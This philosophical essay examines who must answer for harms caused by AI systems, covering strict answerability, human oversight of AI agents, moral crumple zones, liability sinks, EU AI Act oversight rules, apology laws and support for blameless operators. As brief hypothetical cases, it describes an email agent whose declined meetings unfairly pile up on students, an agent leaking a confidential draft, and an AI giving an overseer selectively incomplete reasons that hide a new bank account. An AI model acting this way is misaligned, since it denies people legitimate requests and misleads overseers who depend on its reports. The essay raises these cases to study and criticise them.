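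In *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, Adams (2014) defends responsibility for bad outcomes that are nobody's fault. Views of this kind may seem unfair, and Adams sets out the worry that, because unforeseen accidents can frustrate anyone's efforts, perhaps people should be responsible only for doing their best. Strict answerability is easier to defend than most versions because it requires a conversation rather than a prison sentence, though a conversation with the family of a man who died is still a serious demand.

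When an AI system causes harm, many people may have to answer for it. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, has designed a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but its sensors occasionally mistake a gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan must each answer for all of it. The obligation to answer, like regret, need not be divided between them the way the Miami jury divided the damages. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's obligation, or mean that the victims should approach somebody else first, but it doesn't cancel the obligation.

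The supervisor who sent the shuttle out clearly meets the condition. The supervisor who took over at seven meets it only if failing to stop something counts as contributing to it, and Kiener sets omissions aside. If she contributed nothing, she may need some other reason to take responsibility.

### Becoming answerable by saying so

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems leave responsibility gaps, and asks whether anyone could fill such a gap by a declaration. A patient who consents to an operation changes what the surgeon may do to her just by saying yes. Philosophers call this ability a normative power, and Kiener argues that people have a similar power to make themselves answerable.

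Kiener models his argument on David Owens's explanation of promises. Someone who accepts a promise gains authority over the person who made it, because she can insist that he keep it or release him. Owens thinks the power to promise exists because people have an interest in having such authority and in being able to give it to others. Kiener thinks people have a similar interest after a machine has injured them. They want somebody to owe them an explanation, which treats the injury as a matter between people rather than as an insurance claim. They also want to decide whether to insist on the explanation, because that gives them an active part in what happens next. The people who were involved may also want to be able to give them this authority.

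He also argues from the contractualist idea that moral principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. A principle that let people make themselves answerable would help the injured and burden only those who chose to use it, so it is hard to see who could object.

These interests are at least as strong after an accident as before it, so a person can take answerability for something that has already happened. But she must have been involved in developing or using the system. If a stranger declared himself answerable for the shuttle, the family might find it baffling or insulting. Kiener thinks a declaration is worth more from someone who was closer to the harm or contributed more to it. The supervisor who took over at seven was very close but contributed little, while the engineers who trained the detection software were far away but contributed a great deal. Taking answerability is normally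 optional, but it may become obligatory if the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully.

An ordinary promise might be enough. The supervisor could promise to meet the family and tell them everything she knows, and she would then owe them exactly that. Kiener could reply that they may also want an apology, and that an apology makes sense only from someone responsible for the harm. But if she wasn't responsible before she spoke, it is hard to see how speaking could make her responsible.

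Kiener later describes this as the strongest objection to his view, and strict answerability gives him a better reply. If Carol, Dan and twenty others must all answer for a crash, the victims can't question everyone, and it would be unjust to single out one of them arbitrarily. By taking responsibility, Dan permits the victims to come to him about a crash he already had to answer for, so he isn't creating his responsibility from nothing. This seems right for the supervisor who sent the shuttle out. When the supervisor who took over at seven declares herself responsible, she may only be promising to explain, and the family might be satisfied with that.

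#### Why nobody can volunteer for blame

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose something more drastic for autonomous weapons. A sufficiently senior commander would have to give a "blank check" before taking the post, accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens point out that people already take on duties when they accept a job, and that patients who consent to treatment accept some of its risks.

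Kiener objects that blame implies fault. If the commander did nothing wrong, blame doesn't fit her, and her declaration can't make it fit, just as nobody becomes hateful by saying they are. If she did do something wrong, she is to blame with or without the declaration. When a boy takes the blame for a window his brother broke, his parents punish the wrong child.

Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to strict criminal liability, which doesn't require fault. Kiener replies that such offences are mostly minor, carry little stigma and place the burden on whoever profits from the risk, none of which is true of a commander whose weapons kill civilians. Her agreement to take responsibility would help if it gave her real control, but she can refuse only when she takes the job, before she can know what the weapons will do. If she could also refuse later, she might decline responsibility for the deaths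 the scheme is meant to cover.

The argument about fault seems to rule out volunteering for blame. Kiener thinks an employer may still make answerability a condition of a job, because someone who has to answer can explain herself and need not accept a penalty. An employer looking for a scapegoat could abuse that condition.

### A secretary that acts on its own

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies strict answerability to people who oversee AI agents. Its main example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines requests that seem unimportant. The agent handles dozens of items an hour. If she approved each action, she would lose most of the time the agent saves her, but if she only reviewed general patterns afterwards, she would notice some harms too late.

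Much of her oversight therefore has to happen before the agent acts. She writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should consider in unclear cases, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

In the example, each time the agent declines a meeting, the decision looks reasonable on its own because the slot is taken or the topic seems minor. But over a week, a disproportionate number of the refusals go to students asking for supervision, who tend to write at short notice. The head of the group cares a great deal about her students and would never have approved of this pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it.

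Baum and colleagues argue that the head of a research group meets her obligation to guard against harm by setting and revising the agenda, as a surgeon does by preparing properly for an operation. A student who has lost her supervision can reasonably ask whether the agenda protected what the head of a research group ought to protect. Asking whether she foresaw or controlled one particular refusal would be pointless, since she delegated the work so that she wouldn't have to. She owes the student an answer even if the agenda was sound and she inspected the results conscientiously, and even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the request.

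Her answer could take several forms. The examples below are invented, but the first two follow Baum and colleagues' distinction between justifying and excusing.

| Reply | What it concedes | What she might tell the student |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The student lost a meeting, but the agent was right to decline it | "The grant was due that Friday, so I had told it to keep the week clear. I would do the same again." |
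| Excuse | The agenda was inadequate, but she is not to blame for that | "It should never have treated you like a sales call. I tested it for weeks and had no sign that it would." |
| Apology | The student suffered a loss that she should answer for | "I set it up, and it cost you a month of supervision. I'm sorry. Are you free this afternoon?" |

She might also deny that the agent was involved, if the student's message never arrived, or argue that her role did not require her to guard against the harm.

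Baum and colleagues mention apology as a reply for cases where no other reply is available. An apology would then sound like an admission of fault, since a person with neither a justification nor an excuse is normally to blame. This restriction also fits the lorry driver's case badly, because he may owe an apology even though he can fully justify how he drove. It seems better to let the overseer combine the replies. She can explain that she had no way of knowing about the problem and still say she is sorry, much as Sussman's driver asks for forgiveness without having driven badly.

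If she wrote a good agenda and the agent ignored it, the company that supplied the agent must answer as well. Baum and colleagues hold that she and the company would then both be fully answerable, as Carol and Dan are.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that someone with a flawless agenda has nothing to answer for. As Baum and colleagues describe his view, people are answerable only for harms that reflect their judgement, so that it makes sense for them to look back and change how they decide. He adds that people can respond to the reasons against an act only if they have an opportunity to do so in the situation itself. Suppose the agent exposes a collaborator's confidential draft through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before. The head of the group had no chance to notice the danger, and even afterwards she can't find anything she should have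 done differently.

Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply. He agrees that answerability requires an opportunity, but thinks an earlier one is enough. The overseer could not have caught this leak, but she could take precautions against leaks in general, and she took them because leaks are harmful. She was therefore already responding to the reasons against this one.

Shoemaker could reply that the overseer is then answerable for her precautions and not for the leak. She can give her reasons for writing the agenda as she did, but she had no reasons for exposing the draft, just as the lorry driver has reasons for his speed and none for killing a child. This is a good point, but it doesn't explain why the leak makes a difference. If an equally careful colleague's agent never leaks anything, nobody has a special claim to hear about that colleague's precautions. The collaborator has such a claim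 on the overseer because the leaked draft was his. The harm therefore seems to determine who may ask for an explanation, even though the explanation is mostly about the precautions. Shoemaker might accept all this and object only to calling it answering for the harm.

Kiener's reply covers unforeseeable instances of familiar kinds of harm, such as leaks and collisions. It works less well for a new kind of harm. Suppose the agent answers students at three in the morning, and one student decides that she must be available all night too and becomes ill. If nobody could have thought of guarding against this, the head of the group had no earlier opportunity to do so and perhaps no obligation. But one could also describe the harm as overworking a student, which every head of a research group should guard against. Whether the head must answer for it then depends on how broadly one describes the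 harm, which the reply doesn't settle. AI agents will probably raise this problem more often than lorries do, because they can do many more kinds of thing.

### An overseer who wrote no agenda

The head of the research group chose her agent, benefits from it and wrote its instructions. Many overseers do none of these things. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary skills, so an overseer may just be the employee on shift. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person in charge of one or more agents, leaving out cases in which several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge. They also acknowledge that an employer's rules may determine much of what goes into an agenda.

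Suppose a manager tells a clerk in his first week to approve an AI agent's payments. The company has set the spending limits, chosen which payments he sees and decided how much detail his screen shows. One morning he carefully checks a payment that looks like all the others and approves it, and the money goes to a fraudster.

He did have some earlier opportunities to read the guidance, compare account numbers with invoices and complain that the summaries left out too much. The firm's customers can reasonably ask him whether he did. But he had no opportunity to set better limits or demand a second signature on large payments, so he couldn't give reasons for those decisions even if he offered to answer for them.

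The reply to Shoemaker therefore applies only partly to the clerk. It assumes that anyone with an obligation to guard against a harm also has the opportunity to take meaningful precautions. An employer can't create that opportunity by writing "prevent all fraud" into a job description. If the clerk can't take meaningful precautions, he either has no real obligation or has one he can't act on. Either way, the reply doesn't show that he is answerable for the fraud.

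The customers can still get an answer. Baum and colleagues say that the organisation has its own obligation to appoint a competent overseer, and that the supplier has one to provide a system people can oversee. If nobody can oversee a high-risk system effectively, they think the organisation should not deploy it yet. It would probably be fairest for overseers to answer for what they could influence and for their employers to answer for the rest. The supervisor who took over at seven could tell the family when she pressed the button and whether she had reported any earlier faults. If the trouble was that she had too many shuttles to watch, somebody more senior would have to explain why.

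### Whether the answer stays separate from blame

A person can be answerable without being to blame, but the two are not completely independent. Baum and colleagues write that answerability can still lead to blame if an overseer can neither justify nor excuse what happened, so in practice she has to clear herself. Criminal law usually requires the prosecution to prove its case instead, although Kiener draws on the exceptional rules that shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

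This could be especially hard on overseers, because paying attention leaves little evidence. If people treat a weak answer as a sign of fault, a blameless overseer with poor records will look worse than a careless one whose records happen to be good.

Other people may also hear an answer as a confession. The investigators at Überlingen could not legally assign blame, but newspapers reported their findings as blame. An overseer who says on television that she will answer for a death will probably sound guilty to many viewers, whatever philosophers mean by "answer for". A guarded statement through a lawyer, like Nielsen's, may avoid this, but it is unlikely to tell the victim's family everything they want to know.

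Kiener thinks blame should remain an open question until the answers reveal a fault. He also suggests that a society with a fair practice of answering might not need other kinds of responsibility, such as blame. That seems optimistic, because some families will want somebody punished as well as an explanation, and prosecutors will read whatever the overseer has said. She can probably keep answering separate from blame when she talks to the family in private and nobody can use her words against her. She is much less likely to manage it if a police officer is the first to ask her for an answer.

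### An account or a feeling

Strict answerability doesn't require agent-regret. Kiener says that Carol and Dan can fittingly feel it, but they owe the victims an explanation, an acknowledgement of their part and some assurance about their values. It would be strange if they owed regret too, because they can't decide to feel it the way they can decide to give these other things.

Besides giving an account of the facts, the supervisor has to care about what happened to the dead man and recognise her own part in it. Maddie could describe exactly how she broke her friend's vase, but she was perfectly content once an insurer had paid for it. If the supervisor spoke to the man's family in that spirit, they would learn what happened but have little reason to believe that she took his death seriously. She doesn't have to reproach herself, and the family may not want her to. The experiments by Wahlers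 and colleagues also suggest that people look for concern more than self-blame.

Agent-regret can also occur when nobody is owed an explanation, as with the driver who killed a hermit. Conversely, a physician who helps run the Utah programme may have to answer for a cream prescription she never saw. She should explain how the programme works and why she thought a weekly sample was safe, but feeling that she had scarred the patient herself would not improve her answer.

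## When is it unfair to ask an overseer to take responsibility?

The supervisor might write to the dead man's family of her own accord, or her employer might ask her to. The company's communications director could sincerely say that the family deserves to hear from a human being, and that the supervisor was the one at the screen. If she agrees, the family gets some answers, but nobody may then ask the company why she was watching six shuttles at once.

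### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the blame for an accident, which protects the machine's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it.

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been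 minor "except for human failures".

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle of the wings became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped giving the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

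The pilots did make a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. She objects to how the system's boundaries were drawn. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though decades of research show that people are bad at sudden takeovers. So if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

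Operators are not always blamed for automation accidents. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when the manufacturer's fault was already clear. This suggests that timing matters a great deal, since a supervisor who speaks publicly in the first week may be treated as the cause of the accident before anyone has looked for another.

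### Liability sinks

In medicine, the law can push blame towards the nearest person even without press coverage. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In one example, an AI system recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision, and under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a professional must make the final decision. But she may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

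If the patient comes to harm, he will probably sue over the doctor's conduct, for reasons that have little to do with how much she contributed. To sue the software company, he would have to identify and prove a defect in a program that nobody fully understands. Under the law of England and Wales, software supplied without hardware does not even seem to count as a product. A negligence claim based on what the doctor did is cheaper and needs less evidence. Her hospital will usually pay, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but it is liable in this way only if she is found negligent.

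The last step matters most for a conscientious doctor. She may badly want the patient to receive compensation, but the easiest way for him to get it is to prove that she did something wrong.

Overruling the system may not protect her either. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, warns that doctors may face an allegation of negligence if they reject good advice from an AI and become the obvious target for a claim if they follow bad advice (quoted by Marks & Clerk, a firm of intellectual property attorneys).

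Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pool the risk through insurance, so that a patient's compensation would not depend on finding the doctor at fault. They also suggest changing the AI's role so that it predicts the likely results of each treatment and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. A doctor who worked this way might bear more responsibility, but she would understand the decision well enough to answer for it.

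### How regret weakens resistance to blame

Most people resist unfair blame, which gives an organisation some reason to be careful about whom it accuses. An operator who feels agent-regret may not resist. Elish mentions in passing that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they are at fault. The same could be true of people who know they are not at fault but still feel responsible for the harm.

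Suppose the shuttle supervisor's manager drafts a statement for her to sign, saying that she sent the shuttle out, was responsible for monitoring it, and did not stop it in time. Every sentence is true, but she notices that the statement leaves out the software's missed detection and the number of shuttles on her screen. She has been thinking "I killed him" for a week, and asking for a paragraph about the software feels like making excuses to a grieving family. She therefore signs, though a colleague who felt no regret would have called the union.

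The burden would then fall on the more decent of the two. People with Wolf's nameless virtue are especially exposed to this because they are the least likely to insist on the missing paragraph. An employer can praise an operator for this virtue while benefiting from it, perhaps without noticing.

This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Elish raises the point about legal rights as a possibility and does not test it. In experiments by Anderson and colleagues, observers blamed people less if those people felt guilty about an accident. A remorseful operator might therefore do better with the public than a defiant one, though public sympathy does not help her much if she has already signed away her best defence.

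Devitt (2022) describes a related danger in a chapter on human-AI military teams. Armies often explain civilian deaths by pointing to "bad apples", soldiers who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", soldiers who have lost control of themselves. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the army has put in an impossible position by pairing them badly with AI. Some of these soldiers stop feeling responsible for anything, while others feel too responsible for what a large system did and may suffer moral injury.

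Employers should not talk their operators out of agent-regret. The supervisor's regret is accurate, because she did send out the shuttle that killed him, but she needs to see that this does not mean she should sign the statement. A simple test of the manager's sincerity is whether the company will publish an equally frank statement about its own part.

### Should anyone carry the burden?

Another way to avoid burdening the wrong person is to burden nobody. The philosopher John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps can be welcome in tragic choices, where every option means failing someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it can choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she betrayed the patient who died.

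People often hand tragic choices to others, which spares them but can harm whoever has to choose. Social media companies employ moderators to look at abuse and violence so that users don't have to, and some of the moderators suffer badly. A machine could make a tragic choice without suffering. Danaher thinks much of this benefit disappears if people then insist on holding a human responsible, so they should sometimes leave the responsibility gap open. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people for serious unexpected harm. A legal scholar who had written about the need to close accountability gaps welcomed his challenge to that view in a review for Jotwell.

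Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, denies that delegation reduces responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, they remain responsible for the result because they chose to delegate. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making that choice would have left anyone feeling guilty. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame people for choices that have no right answer.

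He seems to be right about blame. But most of the harm he wants to spare people comes from blame and guilt, and answering questions does them much less harm. The family of a patient who missed out on treatment can ask the managers why they trusted the machine and what they told it to prioritise. The managers can answer without anyone suggesting that they did wrong.

If nobody has to answer the family's questions, an insurance fund may pay them, but the payment doesn't explain why their mother died. The aftermath of the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, shows that punishment doesn't necessarily provide an explanation either. According to an account that Devitt quotes, 12 of the 16 personnel involved were punished, with measures ranging from retraining to removal from command. The charity asked who in the chain of command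 was ultimately responsible but never got an answer.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the dispute about responsibility gaps to an older one about how much the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, matter. Someone who thinks these attitudes are central to human relationships will notice that money and a technical report leave a victim's family with nobody to forgive, while someone who thinks they matter little may believe the family has everything it needs.

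Danaher's argument also applies to few of the accidents that trouble overseers. The software failed to detect the man in the road, so nobody chose between him and something else of value. Declaring a responsibility gap would not spare the supervisor much, since she already thinks she killed him, and it might only take away a recognised way of saying so.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk, and divides the work of making this possible between two groups. Article 14 covers the design of the system. According to Agent Liability EU, a website about the Act, oversight must be possible while the system is running, not only afterwards. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and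 stop the system.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither requirement applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Act leaves most of the rules for AI in cars, trains and aircraft to separate laws on those vehicles, so the two articles probably would not protect the shuttle supervisor directly.

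The same regulation weakened a more general duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Article 26 will still cover overseers of high-risk systems, but an office worker who approves an ordinary AI agent's actions has a weaker claim to training than before.

The two articles create a role and set out what its holder must have, but not what she owes to someone the system harms. A bank could appoint a competent and well-supported person to oversee its lending software, meet every requirement, and still have to work out whether she should apologise to a customer wrongly refused a loan. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, which the organisation, rather than the overseer, has to provide. This is sensible, but the public may still blame the overseer,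 who is very easy to find when a company has put one person's name next to "human oversight".

### When candour becomes evidence

Asking an overseer to take responsibility may also mean asking her to create evidence against herself. In American courts, the other side can generally use a person's own earlier statements against her, and can often use an employee's statements about her work against her employer. If the supervisor tells the family "I'm sorry, I should have pressed sooner", their lawyer may quote her against both herself and the shuttle company. So the company's lawyers may want her to stay silent while its communications director wants her to speak.

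Even if she said she was to blame, a court would still have to decide whether she had breached a duty. People who blame themselves are often wrong, but a jury may find it hard to forget what she said.

Many legislatures have passed apology laws to reduce this risk. They differ in how they would treat her sentence.

| Law | What it protects | Effect on "I'm sorry, I should have pressed sooner" |
|---|---|---|
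| England and Wales, Compensation Act 2006 | An apology is not in itself an admission of negligence | A court can still hear the words and weigh them |
| California, Evidence Code | Sympathy after an accident, in civil cases | Covers "I'm sorry" but not the rest |
| Arizona, law on health care providers | Apologies and admissions of responsibility after unexpected results of medical care, in civil cases | Would cover a doctor's similar apology to a patient, but not the supervisor's |
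| Ontario, Apology Act 2009 | Apologies in civil cases, even if they admit fault | Probably covers all of it, but not in a criminal trial |

None of these laws keeps an apology out of a criminal trial, which is what an operator has most reason to fear after a death. They also tend to protect expressions of sorrow better than explanations. But the family wants to know what the supervisor saw and when she pressed the button, and strict moral answerability requires her to tell them. Under a law like California's, she can safely say she is sorry, but she takes a legal risk if she says much about why.

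### What a fair request requires

Devitt's requirements for moral responsibility largely match the familiar ones of control and knowledge. They suggest that a request to take responsibility is fair only if the overseer had real power to intervene and access to the relevant reasons. The dangers of crumple zones and legal penalties suggest three more conditions: she accepted the role freely, she faces no penalty for harm that was not her fault, and her firm is accountable too. All five conditions are plausible, but each needs some adjustment.

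#### Power to intervene

It seems unfair to ask an overseer to answer for a harm if she could not affect the risk at any point. The supervisor who sent the shuttle out could not have stopped it in time, but she still owes the man's family an answer because she had an earlier opportunity to affect the risk at the depot. An overseer should answer only for what she did with the power she had.

A stop button does not give a supervisor real power to intervene if she is punished for using it. Suppose the company counts every unnecessary stop against her bonus and gives her a warning after three in a month. She would lose her job if she used the button properly. Employers could look for this problem before an accident. Devitt proposes interviewing operators about each step of a decision, asking where they felt responsible, where they felt free to use their own judgement and where they felt capable.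 The employer should expect trouble at any step where operators feel responsible but neither free nor capable.

#### Access to the reasons

An overseer can't fairly be expected to explain a decision if nobody gave her the information behind it, but she can be expected to say what she knew. Nurse M didn't know the label was wrong, yet she can still give the patient a useful answer by saying that it named the right drug and that she had no sign of an error. It would be unfair to make her speak for the pharmacy as well.

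Modern AI systems raise a different difficulty because they can explain themselves fluently. Devitt warns that a language model may give an operator reasons that are real but incomplete or simplified, persuading her to agree without giving her what she needs to judge the recommendation. For example, an AI agent might tell the clerk who approves payments that an invoice "matches the supplier's usual pattern". It does, but the agent doesn't mention that the bank account is new, which is the fact that matters. The clerk needs access to the records, enough time to check the agent's summary against them, and a way to challenge a recommendation without first having to prove it wrong.

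#### Free acceptance

People can owe an explanation for what they did even if they never chose their role. It is reasonable, for example, to ask a conscript who accidentally injures a civilian what happened. Consent becomes important when an employer wants more than an explanation, for instance when it asks an overseer to represent a whole programme or meet the press.

Consent can also justify very little. Elish describes a 2015 proposal from Tesla that drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. A driver who does this has agreed to change lanes, but has hardly agreed to answer for how the car judges gaps in traffic. Jobs also change after people accept them. Agreeing to work with a partner does not mean agreeing to do the same work alone, as Uber's operators later had to. Acceptance should mean that the operator knows what the role involves, can refuse the extra parts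 of it without losing her job, and can decide again when the work changes.

#### No penalty for faultless harm

If a blameless overseer can lose her livelihood by answering honestly, asking her to do so is close to asking her to accept punishment. But a complete ban on bad consequences would go too far. Suppose an inquiry finds that a shuttle supervisor's eyesight has deteriorated in a way neither she nor her doctor could have noticed. She isn't at fault, but the company should not leave her in that job. It can move her to other work on the same pay and should make clear that this is a safety measure.

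The company can agree not to discipline the overseer for a faultless accident, but it can't stop a prosecutor from using her words. A fair request would therefore come with advice from a lawyer who works for her, not the company. If the lawyer advises her to wait, she should be able to do so without anyone treating her silence as coldness. The company can still speak to the family in the meantime.

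#### A firm that answers too

The supervisor is a crumple zone only if her answer protects someone else from having to give one. This suggests that the company must answer too. But suppose a doctor in a small private practice buys an AI tool, and the supplier goes bankrupt before the tool harms a patient. The supplier can no longer answer, but the patient may still fairly ask the doctor why she chose the tool and how she used it. It would be unfair to treat her answer as covering the supplier's decisions.

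When the firm still exists, a joint apology may not be enough. The shuttle company could put its chief executive next to the supervisor at a press conference, say that everyone is heartbroken, and keep the detection records secret. It would share her sorrow but leave her to explain the accident. To answer for the accident alongside her, the company has to disclose how often the software had missed pedestrians before and explain its own decisions, including who decided that one person could watch six shuttles.

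## What helps a blameless operator afterwards?

Even if the shuttle company takes responsibility for its part, the supervisor will go home that evening to people who want to comfort her. Most of them will probably tell her that it was just an accident, which she may not find comforting.

### "Just an accident"

In *The Sorrow and the Shame of the Accidental Killer*, a *New Yorker* report, Gregory (2017) described what happened to Patricia after she killed the motorcyclist. She spent some of the following days in a hospital's suicide unit. When she came home, friends visited to cook and clean, and they kept telling her it was "just an accident". She couldn't stand hearing this because, although she agreed it was an accident, she had taken a man's life. "I hit him!" she cried. "Why does nobody understand this?" She saw "umpteen" counsellors, but none helped. She also wrote to the state's attorney,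 asking him to put her away.

Wojtowicz thinks the phrase can suggest that the death merely happened and that Patricia was just one of its causes, like the glare of the sun. Nagel worried that actions would start to look like mere events, and her friends were treating hers that way. But she chose to drive, and the man died because of what she did. Similarly, someone who slips and drops a vase has broken it, even though he didn't mean to. Friends who won't admit that Patricia killed someone can't help her work out how to live with it.

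This would also explain the letter. Courts punish people for what they have done, so a court that sent Patricia to prison would at least have recognised that she did something. Wojtowicz thinks prison would be a bad way to get that recognition, because it would brand Patricia as a wrongdoer.

That explanation fits her anger at her friends very well, but the letter has a simpler one. Patricia thought that she and the motorcyclist were both in a sense to blame, so she may have wanted punishment because she believed she deserved it. In that case, her friends were right to talk about fault and only phrased it badly.

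Michigan Public (2021) describes the clearer case of Maryann Gray, who at 22 hit and killed an eight-year-old boy named Brian when he ran in front of her car. By her own account, she was not driving recklessly. She was legally cleared of responsibility but still blamed herself, and she said she had thought of Brian every day for 25 years.

Wojtowicz wants friends to recognise that the person killed someone and also remember that she is much more than a killer. Patricia had lost sight of the second point herself, since she said the accident negated everything good she had ever done. A friend could tell the shuttle supervisor, "You sent it out, and you weren't careless about it." This is less soothing than the usual phrase, but she won't have to dispute it.

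### The family's anger

The dead man's family may say something much harsher. MacKenzie (2017), in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, argues that a blameless driver should accept the role of "bad guy" to give them someone to be angry with and perhaps forgive. If a lorry driver had been drinking when he killed a child, the parents could despise him without moral qualms and later forgive him. If nobody was at fault, they can be angry only with bad luck, which is much harder to live with.

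Apologising helps the driver too. It shows that he doesn't take the death lightly, and it can restore his standing with other people. His friends still tell him that he did nothing wrong, which keeps his regret from paralysing him.

MacKenzie compares this to etiquette. Suppose an airline loses a man's suitcase, and he has to attend his best friend's black-tie wedding in jeans and a ripped T-shirt. Everyone knows he took reasonable care, but he is embarrassed and apologises. The couple tell him there is no need, though they might have been annoyed if he hadn't apologised. Likewise, the child's mother can be angry with the driver for killing her child without believing that he was careless.

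Sussman argues that the driver has good reason to take the parents' blame without protest until they can think about the accident more calmly. This applies mainly to the first days, when nobody can expect the parents to think clearly about fault and correcting them would be cruel. They can do nothing with their grief, but they can at least direct their anger at someone.

Wojtowicz agrees that families need some way to move on but objects to making the driver the bad guy. People normally forgive a wrongdoer only if he repents, so the driver would have to pretend that he did wrong or come to believe it, and he might reasonably refuse. Putting him in that role could also feed the family's hatred, because they may start to see an unlucky man as vicious. Treating careful drivers like drunk ones also makes drunk driving seem less serious than it is.

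The wedding guest example partly answers the first objection, since the guest apologises sincerely without pretending to have been careless. But the couple are at most a little annoyed with him. It is much harder to despise someone for years while believing that he did nothing wrong. MacKenzie's argument seems to justify an apology and some patience with the family's anger, but not lasting contempt.

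Wojtowicz suggests that the driver explain what happened, perhaps apologise, and try to make amends. Some tort theorists think that if you accidentally break a friend's fishing rod, you could make amends by mending it, or by taking him hiking if he fished mostly to be outdoors. A death can't be made up for in these ways, so Wojtowicz also suggests meetings modelled on restorative justice, which usually brings offenders together with the people they have wronged. The driver and the bereaved family would meet to understand the harm and its place in their lives, but the driver would not be treated as an offender.

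Suppose the dead man's brother shouts at the shuttle supervisor that she wasn't even watching. MacKenzie would have her apologise and let him be angry. Sussman would probably advise the same that week, but would let her answer the accusation later. Wojtowicz would want her to tell him, once he can bear to hear it, that she was watching and what she saw.

Silence could harm the supervisor more than it would harm the lorry driver, because other people's decisions contributed to the shuttle accident. If she seems to accept for months that she wasn't watching, the family may never ask about the missed detection. She can put up with the brother's anger without agreeing with him, and somebody senior from the company should be in the room to face it too. After what happened to Nielsen, nobody should ask her to meet the family without protection.

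### Three tiers of support

Hospitals have tried to organise help for staff instead of leaving it to friends. Scott and colleagues, who described the six stages of recovery, also designed a model with three tiers:

1. **Colleagues and managers** in the clinician's own department offer support straight away.
2. **Trained peers**, along with patient-safety staff, help those who need more.
3. **Professionals** such as counsellors treat those who are still struggling.

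The University of Missouri's forYOU programme uses this model, and many hospitals have copied it. The Resilience in Stressful Events (RISE) programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital sends trained peers when staff ask for them.

Cobos-Vargas, Pérez-Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Second Victim Support at the Core of Severe Adverse Event Investigation*, describe a hospital in Granada, Spain, that offers staff support before they ask for it. Over two years, trained peers spoke to all 135 workers involved in 23 serious events and identified 47 as second victims. Support from colleagues was enough for seven, and support from trained peers was enough for 33. The other seven needed specialist care, though four refused it. The forYOU team had estimated that support from colleagues would be enough for about 60% of second victims, but in Granada it was enough for only 15%.

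The Granada events were all serious, and a hospital that sends a trained peer to everyone will credit more of the recoveries to trained peers. A more useful finding is that 11 of the 47 people had been unable to talk to anyone about what happened. People like them are unlikely to call a helpline, which is a good reason to contact everyone.

Clinicians also want practical support. In *Avoiding ‘second victims’ in healthcare*, a review of 99 studies, Simms-Ellis, Harrison and colleagues (2025) found that staff wanted it almost as often as peer support. They wanted somewhere quiet to recover, time off, temporarily lighter duties, and advice about the investigation and talking to the family. Hospitals mostly offered support from peers and managers. Staff also wanted to choose any changes to their work themselves, because if a manager imposes lighter duties, it may seem that the manager no longer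 trusts them.

### Popular programmes and measured recovery

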